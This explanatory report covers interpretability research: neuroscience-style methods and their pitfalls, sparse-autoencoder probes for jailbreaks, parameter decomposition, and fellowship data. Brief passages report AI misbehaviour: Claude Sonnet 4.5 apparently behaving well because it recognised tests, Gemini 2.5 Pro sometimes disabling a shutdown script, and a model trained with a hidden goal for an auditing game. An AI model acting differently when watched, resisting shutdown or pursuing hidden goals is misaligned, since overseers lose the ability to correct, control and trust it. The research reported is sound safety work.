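Removing either *A* or *B* alone changes nothing, because the other still passes on the input. A researcher who tried one lesion at a time would conclude that neither part matters. If two other researchers each looked for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour, one might find that *A* is enough and the other that *B* is enough. They couldn't settle which of them was right by choosing the simpler explanation.

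Stimulation can show that both *A* and *B* affect the output. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces *A* to be 1, the output becomes 1. This rules out the explanation that uses only *B*, which predicts that the output will stay 0. Forcing *B* to be 1 rules out the explanation that uses only *A*, leaving only the explanation that uses both. This works because the example has two parts and we know what they are. In a large network, the backup may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it.

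A second illusion comes from patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activity from one input to another. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that patching can switch on a pathway other than the one the network normally uses.

Suppose two of a model's activations behave as follows when it answers questions about state capitals. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. The second is always 0, although raising it would make the model more likely to answer Austin. The pair is therefore (1, 0) for Texas and (−1, 0) for California.

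A researcher now tests the diagonal direction, the sum of the two activations, as a possible feature for the state. Copying the Texas value along this direction into the California question changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, so the model answers "Austin". This makes the diagonal seem to store the state, although the model normally uses neither activation to tell the states apart. A simple control, copying each activation separately, would reveal the mistake. Copying the first has no effect because the model doesn't use it, and copying the second has no effect because it is 0 for both states.

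### Summaries that fail on new data

Researchers often reduce thousands of activations to a few dimensions that account for most of the variation. This summary can look complete but omit something the network needs to perform its task.

Suppose a network adds two independent activations and answers yes if the total is positive. On the texts a researcher has collected, both activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, but the first varies ten times as widely as the second. The first accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, and a summary that keeps only this activation matches the network's answer about 97 per cent of the time. If the second activation varied as widely as the first on other texts, the summary would match only 75 per cent of the time, even though the network hadn't changed.

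The microprocessor study had a version of this problem. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of three games, so their six signals could not include anything the chip didn't do in that time.

Variation is also a poor guide to importance. In Anthropic's workspace experiments, the small J-space part of a concept influenced Claude's answers more than the much larger part outside it, so a summary that kept only the largest variation could have discarded the more influential part. Researchers can guard against this by testing the summary on a different kind of text and by checking whether the model behaves the same when they remove everything the summary leaves out.

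### The argument against borrowing the tools

The Transmitter's *Trading places* (2026) argues that neuroscience's tools may work no better on AI than they have on the brain. Its author appears to be Samuel Gershman, since Rakaar's reading notes, *causality, prediction in neuro, ai* (2026), link to it as "Gershman's article". Gershman is a Harvard psychology professor with a doctorate in psychology and neuroscience from Princeton, according to The Transmitter's *Samuel Gershman*.

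Gershman argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been trading goals. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict brain recordings, while machine learning researchers want causal explanations. He thinks neuroscientists can't replace explanation with prediction. For example, L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict the relief, but treating them with a painkiller wouldn't bring the Parkinson's symptoms back. A causal relationship should still hold after such an intervention, so researchers have to intervene to find it.

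Machine learning researchers therefore turned to recording, stimulation and lesions, and ran into problems neuroscientists already had. Gershman describes localisation illusions and low-dimensional summaries that fail on new data, though he gives no figures for either. He adds that researchers can change a network's output in specific ways by editing weights outside the part that seemed responsible for it. So a successful edit is weak evidence that they have found the part responsible.

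His most general objection is that, in the worst case, the number of lesions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten components have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Even for the microprocessor, testing every pair of transistors would take about 6.2 million lesions. The same difficulty can arise for approximate explanations.

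However, this result covers only the worst case, and a real network may be easier to analyze. Nanda and colleagues didn't test every combination of the 512 neurons in their network, because they knew from the trigonometric algorithm what to look for. The disagreement is about whether anyone can find similar shortcuts in large language models, and a worst-case theorem can't settle it.

### What complete access changes

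The usual reply is that a network is far easier to study than a brain. Adam Shai, who used to record from rats, told Mahalingam that neuroscientists have to choose between humans, whose brains are hard to access, and rats, which are easier to study but can do less. With networks, he said, "you can look at everything." Researchers can also repeat a run and change only one thing each time.

But Jonas and Kording had these advantages too. Their simulation recorded every transistor without random noise and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, yet the standard analyses still didn't explain the chip. Shai himself says that interpretability researchers often can't tell how far their findings apply beyond the cases they tested, or what understanding such a system would look like.

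Controls that are easy to run are a better reply, because they address specific errors. An interpretability researcher can make 100 networks with the same architecture but random weights, whereas a neuroscientist can't make a second rat with the same anatomy but randomly rewired synapses. Some controls, such as randomising a single layer or shuffling a probe's training labels, need at most one extra run of the model. If the real network beats all of 20 random ones, that is enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

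These controls would catch most false positives like the one in the dead salmon study. They would help less with redundancy, because a trained network could pass every comparison with random networks and still have several incompatible explanations. More data wouldn't resolve this. Researchers need to devise interventions for which the explanations predict different results.

### Who introduced the controls

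The record does not show that people with neuroscience training were among the first to ask for these controls, though one would expect them to have been if the training helped.

The earliest tests on random networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites are from 2018 and 2019, and concern saliency maps and probes. The saliency-map study appeared at a machine learning conference. *Dead Salmons* does not give the academic backgrounds of these researchers, or of the group that proposed formal tests for circuits in 2024. Nanda, who trained in mathematics, helped show that patching can mislead. Gershman credits machine learning researchers and a few philosophers with recognising the limits of the borrowed tools, and complains that neuroscientists still haven't taken those limits into account.

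Jonas and Kording recommended checking methods on systems with known answers in 2017, slightly before the first of those tests. Kording worked in a physiology department and Jonas in electrical engineering and computer science. Their paper came first, but that doesn't show it influenced anyone in AI. Gershman notes that machine learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools without meaning to borrow them, and they could have reinvented the controls too.

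Shai's team shuffled the beliefs in its 2024 experiment to check that the fractal wasn't an artefact. That was good practice, but the paper had several authors, including physicists, and machine learning researchers had been using random baselines for years.

Being first to invent the controls is also a demanding test, because neuroscientists could have been slow to invent them and still be more likely to use them. Someone could check this by comparing how often neuroscientists and computer scientists include a random-network control in similar interpretability papers that use probes.

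## How researchers from the three fields reassessed sparse autoencoders

By early 2025, much of the work in interpretability had gone into sparse autoencoders, and several groups had begun to test whether the autoencoders beat simpler methods at useful tasks. The results were mostly disappointing. Researchers who had built their work around the method had to decide how to respond, and their responses are a good test of independent judgment.

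### A test that DeepMind expected the method to pass

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that they had tried to build a probe that used a model's activations to detect harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying). The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

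They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as instructions to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features to generalise better, but it generalised worse. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't fully separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it did worse than the linear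 probe on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe.

To see whether the autoencoder was losing information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. Performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If that drop is on the same scale, the probe would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 before. So the autoencoder had discarded relevant information, though this doesn't explain why no small group of features was enough. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

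The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other clues from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate how useful the autoencoder was.

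Smith and colleagues decided to reduce their basic research on sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the field had over-invested in the method, but they didn't call it useless or ask everyone else to stop working on it.

### Was it a fair test?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse-autoencoder probes in conditions where ordinary probes should struggle, such as few examples, many wrong labels or unfamiliar data. The sparse-autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve on the simpler methods alone.

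*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, calls these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had published a few months earlier. Promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple method to compare against. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, so they are less likely to have given up too easily.

Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, two of the study's five authors, were also on the DeepMind team, so the study is only partly independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had got far better results on toy data in 2022, so the result must depend a lot on how researchers construct the data.

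Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's conclusions from its probing experiment. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a question about sparse autoencoders.

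Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform best. Nanda replied to Marks that he had also considered failures on several other tasks, the method's known faults, and how contrived most of its successes were. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but thought a clear gap meant that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

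Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it weakened the case for interpretability in general. If a plain classifier works well enough, researchers have less need for any method that explains the model. This argument seems right, and it fits what Nanda's team did next.

### The pragmatic turn

In July 2025, Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had once hoped researchers might understand nearly everything important in a network, but now expected a partial understanding that would still be useful for safety.

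His team set out the new approach late that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce the reconstruction error without using more features. In hindsight they couldn't say what a lower error meant. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when researchers delete a layer's activations and to 2.5 when they substitute the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss. But by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for computing power, a rise from 2 to 2.5 is equivalent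 to training the model with about a ninetieth of the computing power. Both descriptions are accurate, but researchers can't tell from either one what they could do with the features.

The team's main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The group had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the increase. Nanda's team doubts this but lists it as something to check.

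In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. They did not need to look inside the model, so the technical tools of physicists and neuroscientists would not have helped, but the habit of testing a rival explanation did.

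One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking researchers to justify their work by its likely impact would steer them away from such discoveries. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that researchers are still making progress toward fully understanding networks, and that such understanding makes failures much easier to diagnose. As evidence of progress, he cites increasingly simple circuits that describe networks more faithfully.

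Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some of the field to continue with it, but think too many people already choose it because they enjoy it. They also admit that it is hard to tell how many researchers are attempting complete reverse-engineering. Without that number, it is difficult to say whether too many are.

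The pragmatic view also has support outside companies. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it enables outside the field. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that understanding has already led to practical improvements, including better designs for some language models. Those benefits might have been hard to predict when the research began.

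### Splitting up the weights

Sharkey, who had helped introduce sparse autoencoders to language models, also concluded that they weren't enough. He, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and others have developed parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

Sparse autoencoders have several faults that suggest they don't find the network's own parts. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for American states may not respond to Texas because a "Texas" feature already covers it. Parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into parts, should limit these faults because the parts must add up to the original weights.

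A network stores its weights in matrices. The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Here *v* is the direction that a part reads and *u* is the direction it writes to. A small example has two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

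For the activation (1, 1), the first part gives (4, 4) and the second gives zero, so a researcher could remove the second part without changing the result. For (1, −1), the first part gives zero and the second gives (2, −2). The activation (1, 0) needs both parts. A researcher wouldn't find this division by looking at single weights, rows or columns of the matrix.

In a real network, the aim of training is to find parts such that only a few are needed on any one input. The rest should be removable in any combination. This is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed together, because two of them might add 5 and −5 to the same activation, so that removing both would leave it unchanged but removing only one would change it.

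The first version of the method needed a lot of memory because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller parts and tested the effect of removing random combinations of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues instead searched for the combination whose removal does the most damage. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

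They report a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders achieve under standard training. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a block's output from its input. The parts were about as easy to interpret and split less often. Some described computations spread over several attention heads, which have been hard to separate with other methods. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the intended effect.

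The edit is the most persuasive result because it tests whether the team could use what they had learned. The comparisons with transcoders measure the quality of the decomposition, and DeepMind's experience suggests treating such measures with caution. The model is also about 130 times smaller than the one DeepMind used.

The removal test also leaves some cases ambiguous, because when a network holds two redundant copies of a signal, each can still appear to be the only necessary part.

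### Anthropic's continued work on features

Anthropic kept looking for features and the circuits that connect them, and published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same month that DeepMind published its negative results. Nanda's team counts this research among the successes because it showed that models plan ahead. So the two groups largely agree that these methods are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

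They disagree more about the methods' other uses. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that sparse autoencoders gave a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Their classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helped when the evidence was scattered. DeepMind found that using the highest values helped little in detecting harmful intent, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information near the end of the prompt.

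Marks thinks that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems, and that most of it comes from correcting how a model reasons when nobody has data that isolates the fault. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on their gender. Marks and his colleagues removed this influence by deleting features related to gender, without using biographies labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

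A similar problem affects a well-known success for sparse autoencoders in an auditing game, in which Marks and others gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with sparse autoencoders won easily. But Marks says searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, and Nanda's team notes that the data contained some obviously suspicious documents.

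By 2026 Anthropic was using other methods alongside sparse autoencoders, such as the Jacobian lens in its study of a global workspace in Claude. DeepMind also kept working on sparse autoencoders, and in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its earlier public collection of them.

### Whether the field already has a paradigm

These disagreements revived an older question about what sort of science interpretability is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet share a set of concepts, methods and standards, which the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm.

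Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued instead that the field had inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. The ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation are also older than the field.

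According to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, interpretability researchers first ran into trouble because they borrowed too little from neuroscience. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were a problem for people studying image models in the 2010s, though neuroscientists had perhaps described such cells by 1998. Sparse coding then brought interpretability up to date with neuroscience. But the piece also suggests that neuroscientists may study activity more than synapses because synapses are so hard to measure. Interpretability researchers have less reason to share that emphasis, since they can read every weight in an artificial network.

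A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that the borrowed ideas were specific to neuroscience, since many date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped much more, and scientists in almost every field remove or increase something to see what happens. Another commenter complained that the field had ignored earlier research on explaining machine learning models, where many of the same problems had already come up.

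*mech interp lacks good paradigms* makes the opposing case, citing the microprocessor study as a warning that experiments reveal little when researchers lack the right concepts to interpret them. Adam Shai of Simplex, a former neuroscientist, took a position between the two. He agreed that the field had borrowed its framework but thought the framework was wrong. He saw the limited progress on language models, even though experiments on them are easy, as weak evidence that it was wrong.

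Shai also questioned whether parameter decomposition was so different. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument, replacing parameters with activations, to show that the argument still worked nearly as well. Sharkey answered that he had never called the method a new paradigm, and that it would naturally resemble the methods whose faults it was meant to fix.

The dispute is partly about words, since Sharkey accepts that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. He also thinks that knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability has since become the better source of ideas. He has no obvious reason to understate neuroscience's value, since he had just argued that interpretability grew out of it.

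### Did positions follow training?

If training in a field shaped people's judgment, physicists might have responded differently from neuroscientists. The table includes the main participants and others whose training is on record, with the date of each person's statement or research.

| Person | Training on record | Employer | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Mathematics | Google DeepMind | Reduced sparse-autoencoder research and turned to practical tasks | 2025 |
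| Joshua Batson | Mathematics | Anthropic | Continued to study circuits of features | 2025 |
| Max Tegmark | Worked in MIT's physics department | MIT | Co-wrote the negative study of probes | 2025 |
| Adam Jermyn | Physics and astronomy | Anthropic | Worked on features spread over several parts of a network | 2025 |
| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | Simplex | Doubted the framework borrowed from neuroscience | 2025 |
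| Trenton Bricken | Systems biology | Anthropic | Reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders | 2025 |
| Chris Olah | Machine learning career | Anthropic | Continued to study features and the interference between them | 2025 |
| Lee Sharkey | Not traced | Goodfire | Developed parameter decomposition | 2025–26 |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Not traced | Goodfire | Developed parameter decomposition | 2026 |
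| Jack Lindsey | Not traced | Anthropic | Continued with features but also used simpler methods | 2025–26 |
| Sam Marks | Not traced | Anthropic | Disputed what the probe experiments showed | 2025 |
| Leo Gao | Not traced | OpenAI | Defended complete reverse-engineering | 2025 |

Sharkey writes that seeing the field as neuroscience feels most natural to him because of his "path" to it, but he doesn't say in the post what he studied. He could count as a neuroscientist who gave up a method from neuroscience.

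Among the researchers whose training can be traced, academic background was a poor predictor of their positions on sparse autoencoders. The two mathematicians responded to the same evidence, but one cut back and the other continued. The two researchers from physics also split, as did the two from biology or neuroscience. Olah, who came from machine learning, continued, as did his colleagues at Anthropic. A dozen people are too few to rule out a modest influence of training, and co-writing a study, as Tegmark did, is weaker evidence of someone's position than redirecting a team.

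### Employers, mentors and access to models

The researchers' positions correlated more with where they worked than with their field. Of the six people from physics, mathematics, biology or neuroscience whose training is on record, the three at Anthropic continued to work with features, and the three elsewhere criticised the method or its framework. If employer made no difference, a split that neat would happen by chance one time in 20. But the pattern appeared only after people were sorted into rough categories, and the three at Anthropic had worked together, so their positions weren't independent.

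A company can influence its researchers' positions by setting their priorities, or it can hire people who already agree with it. Nanda's team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. The researchers would probably say this even if Google had done either of these things. They also point out that Marks and others outside Google made similar arguments first, which is better evidence of the team's independence.

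Goodfire's influence is harder to assess, because the company may have encouraged parameter decomposition or hired people who were already interested in it. Sharkey and colleagues listed both Sharkey and Bushnaq at Apollo Research in January 2025, and by June Sharkey was inviting people to join him at Goodfire. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, which suits an ambitious method. But Nick Cammarata, who also works there, went back to studying single neurons, so the company doesn't seem to require one approach.

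Mentorship doesn't explain the split well either. Olah inspired Nanda to enter the field and was his boss at Anthropic, but Nanda moved away from the ambition they had shared. He had help from his colleague Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team thanks for having been right about many of these points "well before we were". Nanda still used his own judgment when he changed his mind after years of discussion with Shah, but he did so less independently than the published announcement might suggest.

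Access to large models may matter more. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can follow its curiosity partly because it is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, where there is almost always something interesting to find. A researcher with only small public models runs a greater risk of spending months on a quirk. But DeepMind's researchers also have access to their company's newest models and chose stricter rules, so access can't be the whole explanation.

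Researchers' original expectations of the method may explain part of the difference. Nanda had hoped it might lead to a nearly complete understanding of a network, so he had a lot to revise in light of the evidence. Marks says he had treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of grouping activations, and had long doubted that a complete account would be much more useful than a rough one. Two people with equally good judgment could therefore have made different decisions based on the same results.

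DeepMind's test is nevertheless the clearest sign of independent judgment. The team chose a task on which it expected its own method to win, published the result when it lost, and scaled back a programme that had taken much of the previous year. Sharkey also moved away from a method he had helped establish, but he had a replacement of his own to promote. Anthropic's researchers had less reason to abandon features because they were still making discoveries with them, so their persistence is little evidence of whether they would have stopped otherwise.

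## How long newcomers took to judge research for themselves

Neel Nanda had been writing about interpretability for two or three years when his team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Newcomers can get a first result much sooner, sometimes within months, but it's harder to date when they develop independent judgment.

### Dates for eight researchers

The table gives the earliest recorded date for each step, so a person may have reached that step sooner. A dash means no date is known.

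| Person | Earlier training | First dated work in the field | First substantial result | First self-chosen programme | First role judging others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziming Liu | Worked in MIT's physics department | 2022 | 2022, theory of grokking | – | – |
| Dan Mossing | Neuroscience | 2022, reproduced toy-model results | – | – | – |
| Adam Jermyn | Physics and astronomy | 2022, reproduced toy-model results | November 2022, monosemantic neurons | – | – |
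| Lee Sharkey | Not traced | 2022, sparse autoencoders on toy data | September 2023, the same method on language models | 2025, parameter decomposition | By June 2025, recruiting for Goodfire |
| Neel Nanda | Mathematics | 2022, write-up on grokking | 2023, algorithm for modular addition | 2025, pragmatic interpretability | By September 2024, mentoring MATS fellows |
| Trenton Bricken | Systems biology | October 2023 | October 2023, features in a one-layer transformer | – | – |
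| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | 2024 | 2024, belief-state geometry | 2024, Simplex | 2025, mentoring Mateusz Piotrowski |
| Paul Riechers | Physics | 2024 | 2024, belief-state geometry | 2024, Simplex | – |

Sharkey, Nanda and Shai are the only newcomers with known dates for both a first substantial result and a role judging others' research. The gap was roughly one to two years for each of them. Shai was running neuroscience experiments in late 2022, and by 2024 he had a published result and an organisation of his own.

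Shai and Riechers had a head start because they brought a theory with them and knew from it what to look for. Jermyn reached a first result even sooner, but he worked on a problem that other people had already defined. The time to a first result therefore depends a lot on where the problem came from and is a poor measure of a newcomer's judgment.

The dates for research programmes that newcomers chose themselves are the least reliable. Sharkey may have chosen to work on sparse autoencoders himself in 2022, in which case the date listed for him is three years too late. A colleague also partly influenced Nanda's change of direction.

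All eight people also succeeded, so the table leaves out anyone who took much longer or gave up. Jermyn, Shai and Riechers were already experienced researchers when they started. These dates are probably close to the best an experienced scientist can hope for, and a recent graduate will probably take longer.

### What fellowships provide

Many people now enter the field through fellowships that last a few months. One of them, MATS, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Fellows work full-time, usually towards a paper, and check in with their mentor about once a week. For the winter 2024–25 programme, advisers chose the mentors, mentors chose the fellows, and fellows often chose their own projects.

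MATS fellows can apply for an extension. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured outside funding. A research plan gives a fellow a chance to show judgment, but MATS also considers the mentor's opinion.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other sciences, so it's the most relevant fellowship here. Tracking its former fellows would be a good way to find out how quickly scientists from different fields learn to judge AI research. No outcome data comparable to MATS's seem to be public.

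The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and gives fellows less practice at finding a problem, because they start with one that an experienced researcher already considers worthwhile. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, describes 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for fellows in the late 2025 and early 2026 cohorts. Each proposal ran to about 700 words and set out a project for one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Providing proposals makes sense for such a short programme, since a fellow who chose a bad problem could waste all four months.

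Most fellows aren't mid-career scientists. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 10 per cent of that cohort had a PhD and 48 per cent were still studying for a degree. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20 per cent in cohort 6 to 28 per cent in cohort 9. It gives only 8 per cent for cohort 10, but its categories for that cohort add up to 75 per cent, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

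### Why technique comes before taste

Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers, advises them to learn in stages, starting with at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small transformer from scratch and learning to use probes and patching. In one of his exercises, the learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts the model's average activations on the sad prompts from its average activations on the happy ones. Adding the difference to the model's activations should make its answers more cheerful. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

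After that, he recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He advises newcomers to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to end each project by spending at least an hour working out what went wrong. They then move on to longer projects, in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they drop the idea unless it looks really promising. On this schedule, a newcomer could start serious research after about two months.

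Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and decide which results to believe. Nanda thinks it develops much more slowly than technique because the feedback takes longer to arrive. Researchers often discover faulty code or a misread plot within hours or days, but they may not find out for months that they picked a poor problem. Someone whose projects each take six months gets that feedback only twice a year, and even then a project could have failed because of bad luck or careless work.

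Newcomers can learn to judge research faster if a mentor gives an opinion before the results are in. Nanda suggests that they predict what their mentor will say and study the cases where they were wrong. This teaches the mentor's reasoning well, but it also trains the newcomer to agree with the mentor, and Nanda says that many mentors aren't great researchers or have taste that doesn't suit interpretability.

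He also thinks taste often carries over poorly from other fields and can bring unhelpful habits. If he's right, a physicist may have to unlearn some of what made them successful. His view fits Schraagen's finding that psychologists working outside their specialty planned systematic experiments that were unlikely to work in practice. Nanda gives no figures, though, and he has mentored only people who applied to him and were accepted. In his experience, newcomers of all kinds become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are good, so some of the bad habits he sees may have little to do with their previous field.

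According to Nanda, fellows who are completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. They may take much longer to develop research taste, but a mentor can make up for this by steering them towards a good problem and away from dead ends. A fellow's first paper is therefore better evidence of technique than of independent judgment.

### What MATS knows about its fellows

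MATS has the best data on how newcomers perform after they get in. Its mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. None of these ratings directly measures whether the fellow can choose a good problem.

| Cohort | Variance in mentor ratings explained by application features | Variance explained by one general factor | Correlation of research-plan score with mentor ratings | Fellows with at least one publication |
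|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | 62% | – | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 8% | 60% | 0.23 | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 34% | 66% | 0.11 | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 26% | 69% | 0.06 | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The second column comes from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from what MATS knew about them when they applied. The features included education, a coding test and, in cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. According to the MATS text, these features explained less than 25 per cent of the variance in ratings, but the accompanying table gives higher figures for two of the three cohorts.

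Even the higher figures are probably overestimates. The regression for cohort 9 used at least seven features to fit the ratings of 55 people. Seven features unrelated to the ratings would explain about 13 per cent of the variance by chance, half what MATS found. However, MATS had used some of the same features to admit these people, so the features might be more predictive across the whole pool of applicants.

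The mentor ratings distinguish poorly between different skills. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single general factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variance across the four ratings. A fellow who scores well on research execution also tends to score well on commitment to the mission. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating, though some fellows may also be better at everything. Either way, the ratings can't be used to identify a fellow who runs experiments well but has poor judgment about which ones to run.

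Reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans barely predicted later results, even though a plan might seem a more direct test because it commits the fellow to a question. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the scores hardly correlated with mentors' ratings, and their correlations with whether a fellow went on to publish were between −0.03 and 0.08. Reviewers and mentors may value different things, or one or both groups may score too inconsistently for their ratings to measure much.

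MATS also gave applicants for cohort 10 an explicit test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose answers fell below them. If one ranked and one unranked applicant were drawn at random, using the test score to guess which was ranked would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Part of this relationship may be circular, since the mentors' teams could apparently see the test results when ranking applicants.

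The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. So AI help may be enough to get a top score, which makes a written test a doubtful measure of a person's own taste. Nobody yet knows whether high scorers do better research, because the fellows from cohort 10 have no mentor ratings.

Publications are easier to count than research judgment, but they may owe a lot to mentors. About three-quarters of fellows from cohorts 6 and 7 have published at least once, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*. The figure for cohort 9 is low mostly because its fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6.

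People disagree about whether newer fellows are as good as earlier ones. One critic says the median fellow has got worse over several cohorts, and that half of fellows can't explain why AI might be an existential risk. A defender says the bar has risen with every cohort. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that mentors' average ratings have stayed between 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10 since cohort 6. If mentors compare fellows mainly with other recent fellows, the ratings would stay flat even if quality rose or fell.

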